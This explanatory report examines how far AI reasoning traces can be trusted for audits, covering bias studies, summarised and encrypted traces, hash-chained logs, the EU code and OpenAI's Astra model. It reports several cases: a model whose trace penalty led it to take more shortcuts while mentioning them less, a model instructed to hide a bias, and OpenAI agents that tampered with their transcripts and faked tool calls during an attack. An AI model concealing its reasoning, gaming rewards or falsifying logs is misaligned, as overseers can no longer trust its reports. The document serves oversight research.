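An auditor who counted open references to shortcuts would have concluded that the model was behaving much better, although its solutions suggested the opposite. The 61% drop is in how often certain terms appeared, so it doesn't mean that the model mentioned 61% fewer shortcuts. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention then rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

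Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty did not take the reasoning into account. References to shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An outside auditor usually can't tell from a trace whether such a penalty shaped it, so this is a question for the developer. A model might also deliberately conceal an influence on its answer, and the trace may look the same as one that omits the influence for ordinary reasons.

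### Is a trace an explanation?

Barez and colleagues accept that traces can be useful, but object to presenting them as an account of the model's reasoning, because traces often omit a critical cause of the answer, as the hint experiments show.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the experiment on false trust among exam candidates, goes further and warns against reading any meaning into intermediate text. When a developer rewards only correct answers, nothing in that training requires the preceding text to mean what it appears to mean. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a related view from Levy and colleagues, who treat the trace as a stored state of the computation rather than a message to a reader. On this view, a trace can help the model reach the answer even if its sentences do not describe what the model is doing.

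Korbak and colleagues agree that traces are incomplete and that training could make them worse, but still consider them worth monitoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took a similar position in 2025, which Young summarises as the view that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful. Both groups put most weight on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, because the steps then have to pass through the text. Anthropic acknowledges that its hint test did not meet this condition, since the questions were easy enough to answer without a trace.

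This argument applies when the model has to work with the influencing factor itself, for instance by combining several figures from a leaked file. It does not apply when the question is hard but the hint is easy to use, because a model can copy the letter B from a hint without any written work, however difficult the chemistry. Anthropic's finding that traces disclosed hints less often on harder questions therefore does not contradict the argument. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* cites support for the argument from MonitorBench, a 2026 test in which monitoring worked better when the deciding factor shaped the intermediate reasoning and not just the final answer. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) reports a pilot that replaced a model's internal activations at the positions of the trace. This had no measurable effect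 on two factual questions but did affect two of three logic problems. With eight prompts and a model of half a billion parameters, the pilot can only illustrate the idea.

Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting to use traces for different purposes, such as finding decisions affected by an improper factor or ruling that factor out. Suppose the factor influences 40 of 1,000 decisions, and the traces of unaffected decisions never mention it. If 70% of the traces of affected decisions mention the factor, a monitor finds 28 of the 40 cases, which is a large benefit for little effort. Of the 972 decisions whose traces don't mention it, 12 are still affected, or 1.2%. If only 25% of the traces of affected decisions mention the factor, the monitor finds 10 cases, and 30 of the remaining 990 decisions are affected, or 3.0%, which is hardly better than the 4% among all decisions.

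Korbak and colleagues can reasonably point to the cases the monitor finds, and Barez and colleagues to the ones it misses. Barez and colleagues have the stronger case when an auditor has to certify that a decision was free of some influence, because a missed case would make the certification wrong, and the auditor usually doesn't know how often traces disclose that influence.

### Which audit findings survive an unfaithful trace?

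Even if a trace doesn't show how the model reached its answer, an auditor can still use findings about the written argument and evidence from outside the trace, such as a source they have opened or a sum they have redone. Neither depends on how the model reached its answer. Richards and colleagues favour action logs for a similar reason. A log can contain errors and omissions, but it records steps the system actually carried out.

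When a trace cites an improper factor, such as a professor's opinion, the auditor has good reason to investigate but can't yet conclude that the factor affected the answer. The model may have mentioned it and then disregarded it. Rerunning the case without the factor can settle whether it had an effect. If the answer consistently changes, the auditor can conclude that the factor influenced it without relying on the trace.

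The first false statement a reader notices in a trace may have had no effect on the answer. When Lu and colleagues edited faulty traces, the outcome usually stayed wrong. An auditor should describe a step as the cause of a wrong answer only after correcting it and seeing the answer change, preferably in several runs.

An auditor cannot rule out a bias just because the trace doesn't mention it. A sound method in one trace also doesn't show that the model will use that method on the next case.

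## What can a trace reveal about bias, and what does it leave out?

A trace reveals a bias most clearly when it includes an improper factor as a reason. A stereotyped answer is also more likely when a trace contains warning signs such as repeated second-guessing. But in tests of hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, all seven models studied were also influenced by attributes that their traces seldom mentioned. An auditor can detect these effects only by comparing many decisions.

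### When is a shift in decisions discrimination?

An experiment can show that a factor systematically shifts decisions, but whether the factor should influence them is a legal or moral question. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "bias" as a purely descriptive term and treats each bias it finds as a lead for further review.

In one study, for example, QwQ-32B selected 4 percentage points more candidates for interview when their résumés listed fluent Spanish, which the job, a technical role at Meta, did not require. An employer with many Spanish-speaking customers might consider this a fair advantage, but the preference would be harder to defend if the model were treating Spanish as a sign of ethnicity. In a small follow-up with four other models, Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German raised them by at most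 2. That hints at an ethnic component, but none of these results was significant after correction for multiple tests. Even a firm result would not establish whether the law allows the preference.

### Which traces end in stereotyped answers?

*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns in traces that end in biased answers. It used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about two people from different social groups. The clear questions include the information needed to answer them, but the ambiguous ones don't, so their correct answer is "unknown". The researchers counted an answer as biased only if it was wrong and matched the stereotype.

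A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled each trace for six behaviours. To check its labels, two of the researchers labelled 100 traces by hand.

| Label | What it covers | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside demographic knowledge | Claims about a social group that the question does not supply | 0.84 |
| Group assumption | A trait attributed to someone because of their group, with no support in the question | 0.65 |
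| Overthinking | Excessive doubt, such as returning to the same options more than three times | 0.64 |
| Meta-reflection | Speculation about the purpose or wording of the question | 0.64 |
| Bias acknowledgement | A warning that the reasoning may rely on stereotypes | 0.46 |
| Outside topical knowledge | Other facts that the question does not supply | 0.30 |

The researchers dropped two more labels, "missing logic" and "unresolved", because the software's agreement with people was too low (kappa 0.18 and 0.07). The figures in the table cover all the hand-labelled traces, including some the researchers used to choose the judge and its prompt, so agreement on new traces may be slightly lower.

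The full dataset has 250,976 traces from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-120B. Ramineni and colleagues used only the half from the Qwen3 models to find out which behaviours predicted biased answers. About 900 of those answers (0.72%) were biased. The next table shows how much each behaviour multiplied the odds of a biased answer when the prompt contained no warning about bias. The figures are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

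| Label | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | 7.6 | 17.7 |
| Group assumption | 1.9 (not significant) | 9.2 |
| Outside demographic knowledge | 6.6 | 4.6 |

Repeated second-guessing was the best predictor of a biased answer on both clear and ambiguous questions. Under this prompt, openly stereotyped assumptions were not a significant predictor on clear questions, but they multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about nine on ambiguous questions, where most biased answers occurred. Ramineni and colleagues' conclusion that such assumptions were not a significant predictor therefore holds only for the clear questions here, and an auditor should look for stereotyped assumptions as well as second-guessing.

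The study does not show that second-guessing causes biased answers. Traces labelled as overthinking were more than twice as long as the others, and a hard question could produce both a long trace and a wrong answer, though the link remained after the researchers controlled for length. Even in the riskiest combinations, such as overthinking together with a group assumption, only about 30% of answers were biased. Lee and colleagues found that models that go back over their work also correct real mistakes. Overthinking is also absent from some models' traces, such as those of GPT-OSS-120B, which were much shorter.

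The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models to use only the information provided and to watch for bias. On ambiguous questions, Qwen3-14B's error rate fell from 1.30% to 0.16%. On clear questions, it rose from 11.06% to 29.15%. Most of that increase came from the model answering "unknown" when the text contained the answer, so an auditor who counted only stereotyped answers would have rated the prompt a success.

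### Why a score of 0.98 can still mean many false alarms

When the researchers used their regression to predict biased answers in new traces, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.98 and a precision-recall AUC of 0.44. ROC-AUC measures how well the regression ranks biased answers above unbiased ones, while precision-recall AUC measures what share of the answers it flags are actually biased, averaged across levels of recall.

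ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen biased case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unbiased one. Precision-recall AUC is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all levels of recall. Unlike ROC-AUC, it depends heavily on how rare biased cases are. Random guessing would score 0.5 on ROC-AUC but only about 0.007 on precision-recall AUC, so a precision-recall AUC of 0.44 is about 60 times the chance score.

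Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 traces, of which 720 (0.72%) end in biased answers. The rates below are invented but possible for a predictor with a ROC-AUC of 0.98.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Biased traces flagged | Other traces flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 648 | 4,964 | 11.5% |
| High | 70% | 1% | 504 | 993 | 33.7% |

With the low threshold, reviewers could find 90% of the biased answers by reading fewer than 6% of the traces. But if the organisation rejected every flagged answer automatically, almost nine in ten rejections would be mistakes.

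The regression also used the type and topic of each question, the prompt and the model, so these scores do not reflect the behaviour labels alone. An auditor of loan decisions would have no equivalent of BBQ's topics and question types, and might get much less accurate predictions.

### Scoring reasoning for fairness

A fairness reward model works like a process reward model, but it scores fairness instead of correctness. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) presents one for systems that generate several traces for the same decision. Traces with low scores count for less in the final result.

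Ramineni and colleagues used this model as a baseline for their own method, which uses a prompt describing the BiasTrace behaviours to have DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether a trace is likely to lead to a biased conclusion. One comparison used GPT-OSS-120B's predictions of whether 500 defendants in COMPAS, a US dataset, would reoffend. The researchers calculated how much each prediction contributed to the gap in error rates between Black and white defendants, then checked whether the scores identified the predictions that contributed most.

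| Method | Correlation with contribution | Share of the top 10% found |
|---|---|---|
| BiasTrace prompt | 0.38 | 52% |
| LLM judge, scale of 0 to 5 | 0.32 | 52% |
| LLM judge, biased or not | 0.30 | 35% |
| Fairness reward model | 0.01 | 9% |

The fairness reward model did no better than picking defendants at random. The comparison disadvantaged the model, though, because it has about one billion parameters and the other methods all used the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. It was also designed to compare traces for a single case, while this test compared traces across cases.

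The target is also questionable, because a defendant's large contribution doesn't show that race affected their prediction. Under the published formula, the contribution is zero if the model predicted low risk. Otherwise, its size depends only on how many defendants of the same race had the same actual outcome.

On 87 hand-labelled BBQ traces, much of the new prompt's advantage came from changing the question. With the baseline prompts, which asked whether the reasoning was biased, the judge's judgements had a correlation of at most 0.30 with biased answers. Asking whether the reasoning was likely to lead to a biased conclusion raised the correlation to 0.46, and adding the descriptions of the behaviours raised it to 0.73. Traces often include the conclusion, so the judge may partly have been recognising a stereotyped answer.

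### How to find a factor that traces rarely cite

These methods all depend on something visible in the trace. Arcuschin and colleagues instead change the input and see whether the decision changes. Their software needs no access to the inside of the model and no list of suspected biases:

1. A language model reads 30 of the inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes attributes that might sway a decision. It doesn't see the audited model's responses.
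2. Another model edits each input into a counterfactual pair. One version might present the applicant as a woman and the other as a man.
3. An LLM judge inspects a sample of the pairs. If more than a quarter of them differ in some other way that could affect the decision, the software drops the attribute.
4. The audited model decides the original inputs. If more than 30% of its traces cite the attribute as a reason, the software drops it, because a reader of the traces would find it anyway.
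5. The audited model decides both versions of each pair, and McNemar's test checks whether the attribute shifts its decisions.
6. The software makes the threshold for significance stricter to allow for the number of attributes tested.
7. Another model reads the traces for pairs in which the decision changed. If more than 30% cite the attribute as a reason, the software drops it. An attribute that passes every stage is an unverbalised bias.

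McNemar's test ignores pairs in which both versions get the same decision. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the first version, and c the number in which it approves only the second. If the attribute has no effect, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A large value means that the changes lean in one direction more than chance would explain.

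The stricter threshold matters because testing many attributes produces false discoveries. Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions were tested for 84 attributes. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about four would have appeared significant even if none had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0006. The software also tests in stages and can stop early, but only if the evidence passes an even stricter threshold.

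### A loan example

One of these 84 attributes was religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more applications when the applicant belonged to a minority religion instead of the majority one. Arcuschin and colleagues give p = 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ over 2,500 applications. They don't give b and c, but both can be estimated from these figures:

- The difference, b − c, is 0.037 × 2,500, or about 92.5.
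- A p-value of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a test statistic of about 24.1.
- The total, b + c, is therefore 92.5² / 24.1, or about 355.
- This gives b ≈ 224 and c ≈ 131.

The model approved only the applicant from the minority religion in about 224 pairs, and only the applicant from the majority religion in about 131. These counts assume 2,500 pairs, but the result is marked as one where testing stopped early, and its confidence interval is too wide for that many pairs. If the model decided about 1,490 pairs, as it did for another attribute, the counts would be closer to 91 and 35.

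No single trace could have revealed this effect. In one pair, both traces discuss the same debt-to-income ratio, but it is described as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer might reasonably take either view, and someone who read only one trace would see an ordinary financial argument. Religion appeared as a reason in the traces of only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

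Reading both traces in a pair would not have been enough either. The model decided each version only once, so many of the 355 changes may have been due to chance. An auditor who picked one of the 131 pairs might have suspected the opposite bias. If religion had no effect, about 178 changes should have gone in each direction. The evidence of bias is the imbalance between 224 and 131, which is visible only across the whole set.

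Another pair shows that a bias test doesn't identify the right decision. A janitor who reports an income of $156,564 applies for a loan. When the application describes him as Caucasian, the trace describes the income as implausible for a janitor and mentions possible fraud, and the model refuses the loan. When the application describes him as African American, the trace describes the income as strong, and the model approves the loan. A reviewer might well agree with the refusal, since the doubt about the income is sensible. The treatment is unfair because the model raised that doubt about only one of the applicants.

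### What the tests found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025. The table shows how many had unverbalised biases of each kind.

| Task | Inputs | Favoured women | Favoured racial, ethnic or religious minorities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 models | 5 models | Fluent Spanish (1 model) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 models | 2 models | Good English (3 models), formal tone (2 models) |
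| Admissions | 1,500 | 3 models | 4 models | None |

The researchers count 52 biases, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points, but many come from different tests of the same preference. For example, one test of gender changed the pronouns and another changed the first name. Only 35 of the 52 confidence intervals exclude zero, but the researchers calculated them as though the two sets of decisions were unrelated, so McNemar's test is more reliable.

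All the gender effects favoured women, and all those for race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for the opposite biases, but they did not test this. Their hiring task covered only one occupation, so the pattern might differ in others, such as nursing.

The results list only the influences on a model that a reader of traces would probably miss. They omit some of the largest effects because the traces cited them. In one hiring test, a local address raised the interview rate by 20 points compared with an address in a distant country. In another, good English, which 79% of traces cited, raised the rate by 21.5 points.

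Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalised biases, partly because race and gender came up so often in its traces. In one test of race in admissions, 67.5% of its traces on unedited applications mentioned race, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok is therefore easier to audit, but its decisions aren't fairer as a result.

A clean result also doesn't show that a model is unbiased. When the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a bias and hide it, the software detected the bias in 34 of 40 tests. In five repeats of the loan test on Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender bias every time but a bias in favour of minority ethnic groups only twice. With 1,600 pairs and a corrected significance threshold of 0.001, an effect has to be about 4.6 points to have an 80% chance of detection, and most of the effects the study found were smaller than that.

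### How rarely must traces cite a factor?

The 30% threshold means that an attribute can count as "unverbalised" even if traces cite it in 29% of the relevant cases. Arcuschin and colleagues allow this margin because the model that looks for citations makes mistakes. Its verdict matched the human one on 84 of 100 samples, and when it was wrong, it more often reported a citation that people did not see than missed one that they did.

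The exact threshold probably makes little difference to most results, because only 8.2% of the attributes that changed at least some decisions had citation rates between 20% and 40%. The researchers also report how many "significant" attributes in the hiring test would pass at stricter thresholds. But their totals match the number of attributes that entered testing, most of which were never classified as unverbalised biases, so this analysis doesn't show how many of the published biases would pass.

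The 30% threshold separates biases that trace reading would usually reveal from those it would usually miss. It does not set an acceptable rate, and it may be the wrong standard for a lender. A single refusal that cites the applicant's religion as a reason deserves review, even if no other trace mentions religion.

### When an edit changes too much

A counterfactual test works only if its edits isolate the attribute being tested. The judge in step 3 removed 235 of 556 proposed attributes, or 42%. For instance, to test for a preference for prestigious colleges, the editing model replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, which also changed the level of education. Its edits for age also added or removed years of work experience.

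Removing bad tests avoids false results, but it leaves the attributes they covered untested. An organisation that needs to know whether its model discriminates by age would have to write better test pairs itself.

Some doubtful edits passed. One pair was meant to compare casual with formal writing in a request for a holiday loan. The casual applicant wants to relax and have a great time, while the formal one wants the family to recharge and create lasting memories. The model approved only the formal version, but the mention of family could have been the reason. Other edits produced unlikely applicants, such as a Hindu called Miguel Garcia, and a model might respond to the odd combination rather than to religion.

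A researcher rated 75 pairs on the judge's five-point scale and came within one point of the judge's rating 80% of the time. This is weaker support for the judge than it appears, because a one-point drop from 4 to 3 means a pair no longer counts as clean. Before relying on a result, an auditor should read some of the pairs in which the decision changed.

### Testing with the real prompt

The prompt can matter as much as the edits. Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate could remove race and gender bias in simple hiring tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) kept such instructions and added realistic details, such as the company's name and culture or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Where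 biases appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

The traces contained neutral-sounding reasons and no sign of these biases. An auditor who used the simple test would have passed the models, so a bias test should use the organisation's full prompt, including text that seems irrelevant to fairness.

Models still showed bias when Karvonen and Marks left names off résumés and instead added an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Colleges differ in prestige as well as racial make-up, so this comparison alone can't show that the models were responding to race.

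Stronger evidence came from changing the models' internal activations. The researchers measured the average difference between activations for Black and white people in a separate set of examples, then moved the activations for each résumé to the midpoint between the two groups. This substantially reduced the effect of the college. Across all their tests, it brought race and gender gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The technique requires access to the model's weights, which most outside auditors lack.

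Internal differences don't always affect the output. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that a user's race or gender changed how models internally represented the user's expertise, but largely did not change the response feature that the researchers measured. An internal association does no harm in a case where it leaves the decision unchanged, but the hiring results suggest that it might still matter under a different prompt.

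### Does reasoning reduce bias?

The evidence is mixed, partly because studies measure different things. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) used a word-association test. In one version, a model pairs words about careers and families with names such as Ben and Julia. A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no preference.

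| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The last two differences are not significant. Reasoning did not reduce similar associations between words unrelated to social groups, which suggests the models that improved were responding to recognisable stereotypes.

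In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), Pearman, Osborne and colleagues told five open-weight models to think step by step about questions on gender where the right answer was always "unknown". Mistral-7B's accuracy on BBQ rose from 64% to 95%, but QwQ's accuracy on SocioEconomicQA, another question set, fell from 85% to 68%. Across some 27,000 traces, the reasoning was about as coherent when the answer was biased as when it was "unknown". Checking the logic would therefore not have identified the biased answers.

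Arcuschin and colleagues compared the lending decisions of QwQ-32B, which is trained to reason, with those of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model but no such training. Each had three unverbalised biases. Both favoured minority applicants, but only QwQ favoured women, and only Qwen2.5 favoured formal writing. An organisation that switches to a reasoning model would need to repeat its bias tests, because the old results may not apply.

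## Can outside auditors obtain the traces?

Anyone can read the raw traces of an open-weight model, but developers of the leading closed models usually provide only a summary, and sometimes no text. A few outside evaluators have seen more under special arrangements. Access to raw traces may become less useful, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down and have more control over what they write.

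### What developers provide

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware receives every token it generates, including the trace. OpenAI asks companies that host its open-weight model gpt-oss to return the raw trace unless the customer opts out. OpenAI does not offer raw traces for the models it hosts itself.

| Model | What a customer can read | What else the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
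| Open-weight models, such as gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1 | Raw trace | The weights |
| OpenAI's hosted models | Summary, on request | An encrypted copy of the raw trace |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 and later models | Summary or nothing, depending on a setting | An encrypted copy of the raw trace |
| Google's Gemini models | Summary, on request | An encrypted "thought signature" |

In early 2025 Anthropic showed the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in full, but it now describes the text that users see as "never the raw chain of thought". Claude Mythos Preview returns no reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. Customers who "in rare cases" need the full traces of Claude 4 models have to contact Anthropic's sales team. Buying through AWS doesn't avoid the restriction, because AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*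 lists the same change from full traces to summaries.

OpenAI's o3 model sometimes returned no reasoning summary, particularly when it had access to tools, according to a reply on the company's behalf in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. Customers also had to verify their organisation before they could get summaries. An auditor should count the missing summaries and check which cases they come from. If most of them involve tools, the remaining summaries are a poor sample of the model's work.

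The encrypted copies exist because a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic send this reasoning to the customer's software in a form that only the provider can read. The software returns it unchanged with the next request. A bank that uses such a model may therefore have the full reasoning on its own servers but be unable to read it.

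### What an auditor loses with a summary

An auditor can still check whether the reasoning in a summary is sound, but a fault in it may come from the summarising model rather than the raw trace.

Summaries are much weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the "key ideas" and that the first few lines are more detailed than the rest. A summariser may omit a passing reference to an applicant's postcode. It is also likely to condense repeated second-guessing, which was the best predictor of biased answers in the BBQ experiment.

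In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, a monitor that read the raw traces found 28 of the 40 that an improper factor had influenced. If summaries keep only 60% of the mentions, the monitor finds about 17 and misses 23, which remain among the other 983 decisions. The 60% is invented because the developers have not published the real figure. Without that figure, an auditor can't convert a disclosure rate measured on raw traces into one for summaries.

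Summaries can also change when the model doesn't. Anthropic warns customers that it may alter how it summarises. If mentions of a factor become rarer from one month to the next, the cause could be a change in the model or in the summariser.

### Why developers withhold traces

When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it gave three reasons for hiding the raw traces: user experience, competitive advantage, and keeping the traces useful for its own monitoring. For the sake of monitoring, OpenAI wanted to avoid training the model to make its reasoning presentable, and unedited reasoning may contain text it would not want users to see. If developers had to publish every trace, they would have a stronger incentive to train the traces to look good. Google's accidental penalty shows the risk of such training, since the model mentioned its shortcuts less often while apparently taking more of them.

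OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives "safety" as the reason for showing only summaries. Anthropic's reason is "preventing misuse", according to a comment in the online discussion *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output*. Neither phrase is specific, but a raw trace might include dangerous instructions that the model left out of its answer, or personal details from a file it had read.

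The commercial worry is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A trace shows a competitor how the stronger model worked through a problem, so it can be more useful for training than the answer alone. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had been hiding the raw traces of their main models for more than a year. Hiding them evidently did not stop distillation, but may have made it less effective.

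These are good reasons not to publish every trace, but weaker reasons to refuse an auditor who wants to read a few hundred under a contract. Distillation generally takes far more text than that, and the contract can forbid it. Privacy is also less of an obstacle when a bank asks for traces about its own applicants, because the bank supplied the personal details.

### Arrangements between full access and none

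A developer could release selected traces under a confidentiality agreement, let auditors read them on its premises, or give everyone summaries and let auditors compare a sample with the originals. The TRUST system described earlier divides each trace among auditors so that none of them sees the whole.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Read whole traces and run its own software on them | The developer has to trust the auditor with copies, and the auditor may be unable to publish its evidence |
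| Supervised reading | Read whole traces and question staff | It is slow, and the developer controls the setting |
| Spot-checked summaries | Estimate how often summaries leave out something important | Most originals stay unread |
| Divided traces | Check single steps | No auditor can easily see what is missing from the whole |

Supervised access received the most attention in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the evaluators at Anthropic would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

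Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, objected to Krywko that a right to redact would defeat the purpose. He also said that evaluators who share an office and social life with the staff would find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expected commercial and political motives to influence the redactions. Chiodo thought that auditors mainly need access to people, because even a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. That applies to traces too, since an engineer might know whether the developer penalised certain words during training.

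Outsiders can sometimes learn a good deal from what a developer reports. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the traces of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini, and that it had found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the disclosure. But OpenAI selected that evidence, and the reviewer would not have known about the incident if the company had not disclosed it.

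For an organisation that audits ordinary decisions, spot checks may be the most practical option. If an auditor compares n randomly chosen summaries with their originals and finds no serious omission, the true rate of serious omissions is, with 95% confidence, below about

3 / n

A clean sample of 300 therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on the rate. The auditor has to choose the sample, and only after the developer has stored the originals. Otherwise the developer could edit the traces it expected the auditor to read.

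### Proving that a trace belongs to an answer

An auditor who receives a trace months after a decision needs to know that it is the original and that it came from the same run as the answer. A developer can make later changes detectable with a hash, a short code computed from the trace's text. Changing one character produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another text with the same code.

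1. When the model answers, the system saves one record with the input, raw trace, summary, answer, time, model version and settings. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the settings include how much reasoning effort the customer requested, which, as OpenAI explains, affects how many tokens the model uses.
2. The system computes a hash from that record together with the previous hash:

 hashₙ = H(recordₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

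3. It sends the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as the customer or a timestamping service, at regular intervals.
4. When an auditor later asks for a record, the developer opens it and the auditor recomputes the hashes.

Each hash depends on the one before, so altering or deleting an old record changes every later hash, and the new hashes no longer match the copies held by outsiders. The hashes do not reveal the text, so the developer can keep the traces secret until an audit.

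*Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking* reports that session logs saved by Anthropic's coding tool contained a 600-character signature in place of the reasoning. If customers keep these signatures, Anthropic may be able to decrypt them for an auditor later. But the company provides them for continuing conversations, so an auditor would need its cooperation and would have to find out how long it keeps the keys.

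A chain of hashes shows only that nobody changed a record after the system saved it, so a dishonest developer could save a false trace from the start. An agent might also interfere with its own records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the incident, says the agents tried to tamper with their transcripts and faked some of their tool calls. The logging software therefore has to run where the agent cannot reach it.

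An authentic trace can still be wrong or incomplete. In the lending example, the hashes would match for both applicants, even though one trace contains a wrong debt ratio and the other omits the postcode that changed the outcome.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, those that could pose "systemic" risks such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

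Signatories commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, and to its chains of thought where these are available. Models that are about as safe as one the company has already assessed are exempt. The commitment is meant to help evaluators look for systemic risks, and it gives no right of access to an auditor who wants to know why a model refused someone a loan.

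Signatories to the code send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, which must include information that bears on how well safety measures work. The code's own example is a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers in 2025 to evaluate and report how well people could monitor their models' traces, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the code turns this request into an official filing. The code requires developers to describe a loss of legibility but sets no limit on it, and because the report goes to the AI Office, other auditors may never see it.

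### Astra and reasoning without text

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model used a technique that would make less of its reasoning visible. The technique is called recurrent depth, or a looped Transformer.

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a model's depth, the number of layers each token passes through, as how far the model can think before it has to write something down. A looped model runs some of its layers more than once. For example, a model with 80 layers that runs the middle 40 twice gives each token 120 layers of computation, although the developer has to store only 80. The intermediate results are lists of numbers, so nothing readable appears until the model generates the next token.

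Recurrent depth can save money. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, notes that it can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, and that businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models.

How much an auditor loses depends on the number of loops. Suppose a problem takes a model 5,000 tokens of dependent steps. In the simplest case, doubling the depth would cut that to 2,500 tokens, which is still plenty for an auditor to read. With a hundred times the depth, 50 tokens might be enough. Real problems don't divide so neatly, but the example explains why people who agreed on the facts disagreed about how worried to be.

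OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim took this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Many critics worried more about what would come next. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, who did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor but warned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. Others told Kahn they feared competitors would copy the technique and take it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company had crossed one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true.

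Outsiders could not check Pachocki's figure because they could not inspect the architecture, and OpenAI had only promised to release more details later. The figure also does not account for a model getting better at using each layer without having more of them. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on it was gradually diminishing.

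The system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report OpenAI released with the model, supports that view. It includes a test of controllability, which is how often a model can follow an instruction about its own trace, such as avoiding a certain word. OpenAI had tested 13 reasoning models in March 2026, and none did so more than 15.4% of the time. In the system card's comparison of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

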